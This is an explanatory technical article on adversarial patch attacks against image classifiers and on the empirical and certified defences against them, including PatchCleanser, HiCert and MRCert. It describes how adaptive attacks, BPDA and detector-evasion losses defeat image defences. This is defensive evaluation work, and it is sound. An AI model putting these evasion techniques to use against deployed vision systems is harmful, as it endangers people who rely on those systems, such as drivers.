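Smoothing appears to remove the threat almost completely, but it lowers accuracy on clean photographs by 4.6 points. Watermarking works better on attacked photographs than on clean ones because it masks the area that the saliency map highlights. That area is the patch if there is one, and otherwise it is the object the network has to classify.

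But the attacker in this table did not know about the defences and designed the patches to fool the undefended classifier. The defences then disrupted them.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

An attacker who does know about a defence would like to compute the gradient through the whole system, cleaning step included. Many defences make that gradient useless without making the classifier any more robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called these obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three kinds, and each has a known remedy:

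- **Shattered gradients.** Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. A change from 100 to 113 does have an effect, because 113 becomes 128. The attacker runs the rounding as usual when classifying the picture, but pretends when computing the gradient that rounding returns its input unchanged. This trick is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
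- **Random gradients.** If the defence resizes or crops the picture at random, the gradient from one run may point the wrong way in the next. The attacker averages over many runs, as the makers of printed patches do over many viewpoints.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** Some defences pass the picture through a network again and again. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, less than a thousandth of a trillionth of it is left. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to travel through the loop.

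Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference and circumvented seven. Those defences were designed to counter noise spread over the whole picture, but patch defences had the same weakness.

### From 78% to 14%

The researchers who developed local gradients smoothing knew about this work and tested their method against BPDA. With a 42 × 42 patch, the attack succeeded on 18% of photographs, compared with 88% without a defence. They concluded that smoothing was by far the most resistant of the methods they compared.

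In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) then repeated the test with a different adaptive attack, which included the smoothing step in the gradient calculation instead of treating it as if it had no effect. The selection of blocks has no useful gradient, but the multiplication does, which was enough for the attack to work. BPDA worked against watermarking. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs when the attack ignores the defence and when it accounts for it.

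| Patch size | Smoothing, ignored | Smoothing, taken into account | Watermarking, ignored | Watermarking, taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The patches could sit only in the corners of the picture, so even this attacker was weaker than a real one might be.

The most likely reason the first adaptive test gave such a reassuring result is that BPDA assumes the cleaned picture looks much like the original. That is roughly true of JPEG compression but not of a step that turns rough pixels black, so the attacker keeps improving a pattern that the defence then erases. With the true gradient, the optimiser can find patterns smooth enough to get through. The first test also fixed the patch's location and the target label in advance, whereas Chiang and colleagues let the attacker choose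 a corner and accepted any wrong label.

An adaptive attack has to fit the defence it tests, so it isn't enough for a paper to report that it used one. *PatchCleanser* (2021) says these failures led researchers to turn to defences that come with a proof.

### Cutting the patch out and filling the hole

Later defences look for the patch with a trained network instead of a fixed rule, and Kumar and Agarwal's survey includes several. Segment and Complete marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, then extends the marked area to a full patch shape so that no strip of the pattern remains at the edge. PatchZero sets the marked pixels to zero. A third method measures entropy, which is how unpredictable the pixels in a region are, and a fourth locates the patch with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

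*Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* removes the patch and fills the hole with plausible content. It argues that smoothing a picture destroys evidence for the correct label along with the patch. A filled region should at least not add straight edges or a large black square, which can mislead a classifier on their own.

All of these methods have trouble with an attacker who expects the patch to be removed. Well-placed grey rectangles alone can change a label, so an attacker can put a patch over the most important part of the object, and the defence will remove that part along with the patch. Repainting helps only if the generator can reconstruct what was there, and if an elephant's head is missing, the rest of the picture may not contain enough information. Removal should work better against targeted attacks, because a grey hole contains little evidence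 for the attacker's chosen label, such as "toaster".

The attacker can also try to hide the patch from the defence, for example by blending it into its surroundings, as Dutta and Zhang did.

### A detector meets unfamiliar patches

A detector only has to decide whether a picture contains a patch. An operator can then reject the picture or have a person look at it. According to *Jujutsu* (2021), an early detector called SentiNet had limited success and offered no way to recover the correct label. The paper describes a method that both detects patches and recovers the correct label.

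Kumar and Agarwal presented a newer detector at the AISTATS conference in 2026. They pasted ten ready-made patches into photographs from two large collections, ImageNet and COCO. An existing network, either VGG16 or a vision transformer, turned each picture into a list of features, and a simple classifier used the list to label the picture clean or patched.

A detector using VGG16's features was 99.3% accurate on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet when tested on the same patch it had trained on. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such figures can create a false sense of security. To show why, they trained detectors on one patch and tested them on the other nine. The best combination, a vision transformer's features with a linear classifier, was 79.9% accurate on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Random noise in the pictures lowered its accuracy by another 5 or 6 points.

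When attacks are rare, a detector with 80% accuracy raises far more false alarms than correct ones. If it is right about 80% of clean pictures and 80% of patched ones, and 10 pictures out of 10,000 have a patch, it finds 8 of the patched pictures but also raises 1,998 false alarms, or about 250 for each patched picture it finds.

The harder test still leaves out the attacker. All ten patches existed before the detector did, and their makers had optimised them against three older networks. They hardly affect some newer ones. A vision transformer's accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 82.7% when the patches were added. Nobody tried to make a patch that the detector would miss, though this looks feasible. The best detector is a linear score on top of a differentiable network, so an attacker could minimise

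loss for the target label + c · detector's score

where c sets how much weight to give to staying hidden. The 99% and the 80% measure how well the detector recognises patches by people who weren't trying to evade it.

### What a credible test includes

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard shows that incomplete tests have often misled researchers. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, an ordinary network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.0%. Three of the listed defences, two of them from leading conferences, score 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%. Adversarially trained networks remain much more accurate. Madry and colleagues' 2018 network scores 44.04%, and the best entry, which was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, scores 73.71%.

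AutoAttack can miss weaknesses too, so the leaderboard also records the lowest accuracy that anyone has found:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Lowest known | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a large convolutional network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Gradient attacks combined with BPDA |
| A network with a "neural ODE" block | 71.28% | 64.20% | Attacks computed on the simpler network it was built from |
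| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest outputs in each layer | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack, plus one gradient attack |

The neural ODE result is the most instructive because the attack that worked never used the defended model's gradient. An attack computed elsewhere should normally do worse than one computed on the target. When it does better, the target's gradient is probably misleading. RobustBench restricts which models it accepts for a similar reason. Its project page explains that defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation loop often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

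*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* draws on a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which asks for adaptive attacks, several different kinds of attack, and evidence that each one has run long enough to converge. The failures above suggest how to apply it to a patch defence:

1. State the threat model, including the size, shape and number of patches.
2. Let the attacker know the defence completely and choose the patch's position as well as its content.
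3. Attack the whole system at once. If it contains a detector, the patch has to fool the classifier and pass the detector.
4. Use the true gradient where there is one, an approximation where there isn't, and a search that needs no gradient as a check.
5. Repeat the attack from different random starts, and confirm that more steps no longer help.
6. Make the patch larger and larger. If accuracy stays high when the patch fills most of the picture, the attack is broken.
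7. Report clean accuracy and false alarms next to accuracy under attack.

Defences against black-box attackers also need testing against attacks designed to evade them. Some systems keep a record of incoming pictures and block a user whose queries look like an attack in progress, and several were claimed to stop every attack. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues got past one of them on 39% of pictures by putting a different border around each query to hide how similar the queries were.

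### Where an unproven defence still helps

Adversarial training is worth its drawbacks where faint noise is a real threat, for instance when strangers can upload image files. The gain on ImageNet, from nearly 0% to 71%, has held up against a standard set of strong attacks, but it applies only up to the noise limit tested. Unlike a filter, adversarial training adds no computation when the classifier is in use.

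Filters and detectors are useful mainly for stopping someone who downloads and prints a known patch without knowing what software is behind the camera. The 70.9% figure for local gradients smoothing is a fair estimate against that person, but it is far too high against an expert who has a copy of the system. Keeping the defence secret may slow the expert, but a patch that fools a guessed version of the system can also fool the real one.

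A combination of defences can be harder to beat than any one of them. Naseer, Khan and Porikli recommend detecting large changes, cleaning up small ones, and passing the result to an adversarially trained classifier. Ali and colleagues added random cropping to systems that watch for suspicious queries and cut the attacks' success rate by up to 26.5%, which gives some support for combining methods. The combination needs its own adaptive test, since an attacker will target all the parts together.

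## Defences that come with a proof

With some defences, the defender can prove that no attack of a specified kind can make the classifier mislabel a given photograph. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failed attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the defender has this proof.

*PatchCleanser* reports both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The defended classifier was 77.2% accurate against an attack that took 100 steps at one random patch position, and 69.9% against one that took 200 steps at ten positions. Its certified accuracy was 63.6%. The strongest possible attack would therefore leave its accuracy on these photographs between 63.6% and 69.9%.

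The guarantee holds only under the assumed threat model. Most of this work assumes a single square patch of at most a known size. The attacker may put it anywhere, fill it with anything, and know every detail of the defence. If the real patch is larger, the proof no longer applies. Checking the proof also requires the correct label, so certified accuracy describes a labelled test set and doesn't tell a user whether a new photograph is protected.

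*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) divides these defences into certified recovery, which guarantees the correct label despite the patch, and certified detection, which guarantees only a warning. The warning is easier to guarantee, but the system needs a fallback whenever one occurs.

### Limiting what a small region can contribute

Chiang and colleagues, who broke two patch filters with adaptive attacks, also built the first certified defence against patches. Their method lets every pixel inside the patch take any possible value and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest output each unit could have. If the correct class's lowest possible score is still above every other class's highest, no patch at that position can change the label. The ranges widen at each layer, and training a network to keep them narrow takes a lot of computation.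 On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture, the method classified 47.8% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of pictures it classified correctly with a proof that no such patch could change the label, was 30.8%. The method needed too much computation to run on ImageNet.

Clipped BagNets limit every local score to a fixed range, so a few extreme scores can't outweigh the rest. The patch affects only a few scores because BagNets have small receptive fields.

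Suppose a network classifies windows of 17 × 17 pixels, one every 8 pixels, in a 224 × 224 photograph. That makes 26 × 26 windows, or 676. A 32 × 32 patch overlaps at most 6 windows in each direction, or 36 in total. If each window gives every class between 0 and 1 point, the patch can take at most 36 points from "elephant" and add at most 36 to "tabby cat". If "elephant" leads every other class by more than 72 points on the clean photograph, the label will stay the same whatever the patch contains.

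Derandomised smoothing, by Levine and Feizi, replaces the scores with votes. The classifier labels one small region of the picture at a time, such as a vertical band, and each label counts as one vote. With bands 25 pixels wide, starting at each of the 224 columns and wrapping round at the edge, a patch 32 pixels wide touches 32 + 25 − 1 = 56 bands. The patch could switch each of those votes from the correct class to its nearest rival, so the correct class needs a lead of more than 112 votes. The method is called "derandomised" because it uses every band instead of a random sample, which makes the guarantee certain rather than probable.

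PatchGuard also relies on small receptive fields, but before adding up the local evidence for a class, it removes the area with the most evidence for that class. This removes extreme scores that an attacker produces in one place, and moderate scores may not be enough to change the predicted label.

The table gives results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the picture, which is about 32 × 32 pixels.

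| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 12 ms |
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| PatchGuard with a BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |

Undefended classifiers reach 80% to 90% accuracy on clean photographs, so few users would accept a network that mislabels nearly half of them in return for a guarantee on a quarter. The small receptive fields that make these proofs possible also prevent the network from using the whole object.

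### Covering a patch without knowing where it is

PatchCleanser, by Chong Xiang and colleagues at Princeton, covers parts of the picture with masks and doesn't change the classifier's design. If a mask hides the whole patch, the attacker has no influence on what remains. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the set of masks has to include one that hides the whole patch for every possible position.

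For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions per side, the step s between masks and the mask width m are

s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the step is 193/6, rounded up to 33, and the mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to end at the picture's edge. The first mask hides any patch that starts between pixels 0 and 32. A patch that starts at pixel 33 extends past the first mask, but the second mask covers it, and so on across the picture. Six positions in each direction give 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture.

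The defence then works in two rounds:

1. Classify the picture 36 times, once under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, find the most common label and set it aside. Take each mask that gave a different label, leave it in place, and add each of the 36 masks as a second one. If the label stays the same every time, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

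Suppose an attacker puts a "tabby cat" patch on a photograph of an elephant, with the patch's top left corner at pixel 100 in both directions. Only the mask that starts at pixel 99 in both directions covers the whole patch. A mask that starts at 66, for instance, ends at 129 and leaves two columns or rows of the patch visible. In the worst case, the classifier outputs "elephant" under the one mask that covers the patch and "tabby cat" under the other 35, so a majority vote would return "tabby cat". In the second round, PatchCleanser keeps the mask that gave "elephant" and adds each of the others in turn. The patch stays hidden, so the classifier still outputs "elephant" each time, and PatchCleanser returns that label.

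### Why agreement on every pair guarantees the label

The example works only if the classifier can still recognise the elephant with two masks on it. To certify a photograph, the defender runs the classifier on the clean version with each of the 36 masks and each of the 630 pairs of masks. If all 666 labels are correct, no patch of the assumed size can make PatchCleanser return a wrong label.

To see why, let A be a mask that hides the patch. Under A, the attacked photograph is identical to the clean photograph under A. A wrong label could come out of the procedure at three points, and each leads to a contradiction:

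- **All 36 masks agree on a wrong label.** This can't happen, because the classifier gives the correct label under A.
- **A mask B with a wrong label passes the second round.** One of the second masks is A. With A and B both in place, the patch is hidden and the classifier sees a pair that the defender has already checked, so it gives the correct label. That breaks the agreement, and B fails.
- **Nothing passes, and the most common label is wrong.** Then A disagreed with the most common label in the first round, so the defence tested it in the second. Every pair that includes A gives the correct label, so A would have passed.

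The proof holds for any classifier design and covers everything the attacker could put in the square, however the attacker found it. It therefore holds even if the attacker knows all the masks and parameters.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the classifier gets even one of the 666 masked pictures wrong, the photograph is not certified, even if no patch could exploit the failure.

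With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. The undefended transformer scored 84.8%, so the defence lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than one point. With a ResNet, PatchCleanser reached 81.6% clean accuracy and 53.0% certified accuracy. Part of this performance comes from training with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training pictures. Without Cutout, the ResNet's certified accuracy was 41.6%.

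Certified accuracy varied widely by class, from 100% for hamsters to 4% for the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed. Small objects do worse because a mask can cover them entirely.

PatchCleanser is also slow because it runs the classifier so many times. It took 672 milliseconds per photograph on one graphics card, compared with 17 for the transformer alone. Using only four masks, each 128 pixels wide, cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

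### One round instead of two

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is designed to remove the second round. It places smaller masks more densely, so that at least k of them cover any possible patch, with k = 6 in the main experiments. The classifier runs once per mask. If all the labels agree, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree, it returns the label that appears exactly k times, or the most common label if there is no such label.

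For a 2% patch on ImageNet, the paper reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser. It also describes the method as needing much less computation, because the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks n, while PatchCleanser's can grow with n².

Neither claim is secure. The comparison of costs ignores that the two methods use different numbers of masks. For the 2% patch, CertMask's masks are 48 pixels wide, and its own formula then requires

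(3 × 224/16) × (2 × 224/16) = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks

With 36 masks, PatchCleanser runs the classifier 36 times when the first round of predictions agrees and at most 666 times when it doesn't. The paper gives no running times. In a variant of PatchCleanser, the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of masks. It compares masks that give different labels, two at a time, and eliminates one of each pair, which takes at most 71 runs with 36 masks. This variant has the same certified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy.

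The problem with the 75.5% is more serious. Lyu and colleagues prove that their masks hide every patch often enough, but not that their voting rule then picks the correct label. It can pick the wrong one. Suppose a patch on an elephant photograph makes the classifier answer "tabby cat" under only 6 of the 1,176 masks and "elephant" under the rest. The rule returns "tabby cat" because that label appears exactly six times.

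If a classifier labels an image correctly under every single mask, that guarantees a warning but not recovery of the correct label. Minority Reports, an older detection method that also uses one round of masks, certified 74.3% of ImageNet photographs in PatchCleanser's tests, close to CertMask's 75.5%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that CertMask's figure is closer to a measure of detection than of recovery. Until someone supplies the missing step in the proof, it shouldn't count as certified accuracy in the same sense as PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

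### Warnings instead of corrected labels

A basic certified detector classifies the whole picture, then classifies it again under each mask, and raises an alarm if any label differs. It certifies a picture if the classifier gives the correct label under every mask. In a certified picture, any patch that produces a wrong label triggers the alarm, because the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label.

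*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which extends this to photographs that the classifier mislabels under some masks. HiCert certifies a photograph if the classifier's confidence in each of those wrong labels is below a threshold τ. It raises an alarm if the label under any mask differs from the label of the unmasked picture, or if any matching label has a confidence below τ.

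The proof again uses the mask that hides the patch. Under that mask, the classifier gives the same output for the attacked picture as for the clean one. If that output is the correct label, it differs from the attacker's label and triggers the alarm. If it is a wrong label, its confidence is below τ, so it triggers the alarm even if it matches the attacker's label.

A higher threshold lets HiCert certify more photographs but also causes more false alarms. The table gives results on ImageNet for a 32 × 32 patch and a classifier with 82.5% clean accuracy. The false alarm rate is the share of correctly labelled clean photographs that trigger an alarm, and the other columns are shares of all photographs.

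| Detector | Correctly labelled and certified | False alarms | Certified and passed without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

With τ = 1, HiCert would certify every photograph but also raise an alarm on every one. The 82.0% is therefore almost meaningless without the 48.6% next to it. The basic detector does best in the last column, which is more useful to someone who wants the system to run on its own.

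HiCert still makes sense where a missed attack would be much worse than a false alarm. At τ = 0.8, the classifier correctly labelled 97.5% of the clean photographs that raised no alarm, compared with 91.3% for the basic detector. At a checkpoint, staff could inspect the half that did raise an alarm. A driverless car has no staff to do this, and an attacker who can't change a label may settle for setting off the alarm every time.

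### Certificates for pictures that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's check starts from a clean photograph, but a deployed system receives pictures that an attacker may already have altered. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) look for a certificate that the system can issue for a picture that may have been altered.

Some defences can prove, without the original picture, that a sticker hasn't changed their answer. They do this by proving that no further patch of the same size would change their answer for the picture with the sticker. One possible patch is the piece of the original scene that the sticker covered. Pasting it in would restore the clean picture, so the clean picture must get the same answer.

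PatchCleanser's check can't certify an incoming picture if a patch has already changed its label. The mask that hides the patch brings the original label back, so the labels disagree and the check fails. MRCert uses up to four masks at once, because its proof has to cover both the patch already in the picture and one more. When the labels under pairs of masks disagree, MRCert looks for a single mask after which adding any two others leaves the label unchanged, and returns that label. If adding any three others also leaves it unchanged, MRCert issues a certificate.

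The test used 500 ImageNet photographs with patches from a real attack. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the pictures whose label a 16 × 16 patch had changed. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, did so for 0%, as expected from the argument above. With 32 × 32 patches, the figures were 24.8% for MRCert and 0% for PatchCURE.

The extra masks make the condition harder to meet. For 32 × 32 patches, MRCert's certified accuracy on clean photographs was 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. MRCert could guarantee in advance for only 15.6% of clean photographs that every patched version would also get a certificate. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

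A certificate of this kind also doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. If the classifier would label the clean image of the elephant "tusker", MRCert may certify "tusker".

### Traffic signs and their central symbols

A classifier can usually still recognise an elephant when a mask hides part of the photograph, because the trunk, ears, legs and large area of skin all help identify it. Speed limit signs differ only in the two or three digits in the middle, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same if a mask hides those digits.

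Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, measured how masking affects classification on a German dataset with 43 kinds of traffic sign. They assumed a patch covering 2.4% of the picture and used 36 masks. With a small convolutional network, a single mask near the edge caused an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four masks over the centre caused one of 50% to 59%. PatchCleanser can certify a picture only if the network labels all 666 masked versions correctly, so it could not certify any of the 651 speed limit signs in the test.

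The remedy was to train the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks. In half the cases, the first mask came from the middle of the picture. The masks and the proof stayed the same. The table gives results for 2,000 test pictures. The last column comes from an actual attack with a patch that targeted the undefended network.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy with the defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack with the defence |
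|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network, with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.6% of the attacked signs without the PatchCleanser defence, two percentage points more than with it.

The jump from 4.8% to 60.0% overstates what the new training adds to PatchCleanser, because Saxena and colleagues left Cutout, which PatchCleanser normally includes, out of their baseline. Cutout blanks out random squares and might have produced much of the same improvement, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the new training. The researchers also trained each network only once.

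Training can teach a network to use the parts of a digit that the masks leave visible, but it can't help when two masks hide a digit completely. Smaller masks would hide less, but there would be more pairs to check. The proof covers only the classifier, so it doesn't help if a sticker makes a car's detector miss a sign.

### Attacks outside the assumed square

A proof for a 32 × 32 square holds for any change that fits inside such a square, including irregular shapes, faint noise and several small pieces close together. It doesn't hold for a long thin strip, two stickers at opposite ends of the image or faint noise across the whole image.

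DorPatch, an attack presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, exploits this limit. It spreads its change across the picture instead of confining it to one square, so no single mask hides all of it. If enough of the pattern stays visible whichever mask is applied, all 36 first-round labels agree on the wrong answer and PatchCleanser returns it. The labels may also agree under every pair of masks, which makes the attacked picture look like one that the defence protects. The theorem still holds, because it only covers patches that a single mask can hide completely.

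The defender can widen the conditions that the proof covers, but certified accuracy falls. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture, from a strip one pixel high to a 22 × 22 square, PatchCleanser needs masks of six different shapes. On 500 ImageNet photographs, covering all these rectangles lowered its certified accuracy to 49.8%, from 68.2% for squares alone. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two separate squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for one square of 2%.

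The number of checks also grows quickly with the number of patches. For two patches, the classifier must be right under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 such combinations, compared with 666 for one patch. Covering ten scattered pieces this way is impractical, and that many masks would leave little of the image to classify.

### Clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet

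The table compares defences that guarantee the correct label despite one patch covering 2% of the image. Like derandomised smoothing, the first two classify small regions of the image and take a vote, with a vision transformer as the classifier. The others use masks.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed vision transformer | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ViP | 70.8% | 41.4% |
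| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 82.4% | 64.9% |

Greedy Cutout is a training method that blanks out the squares whose removal hurts the classifier most. Lyu and colleagues quote its result to compare with their own. The networks and their training differ between rows, so a gap of a few points may have little to do with the defence.

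The best methods now lose one to three percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with about thirty for PatchGuard and its contemporaries, so clean accuracy is no longer the main obstacle. However, PatchCleanser still provides no guarantee for about a quarter of the photographs it labels correctly, and an attacker who can choose the scene will look for those.

Certified accuracy also falls as the patch grows. PatchCleanser's was 46.1% for a 64 × 64 patch (8% of the picture) and 20.5% for a 112 × 112 patch (25%). The original toaster sticker had to cover about 10% of the picture to work reliably, so the usual benchmark, a 2% patch, is easier to defend against than the attack that started this line of research.
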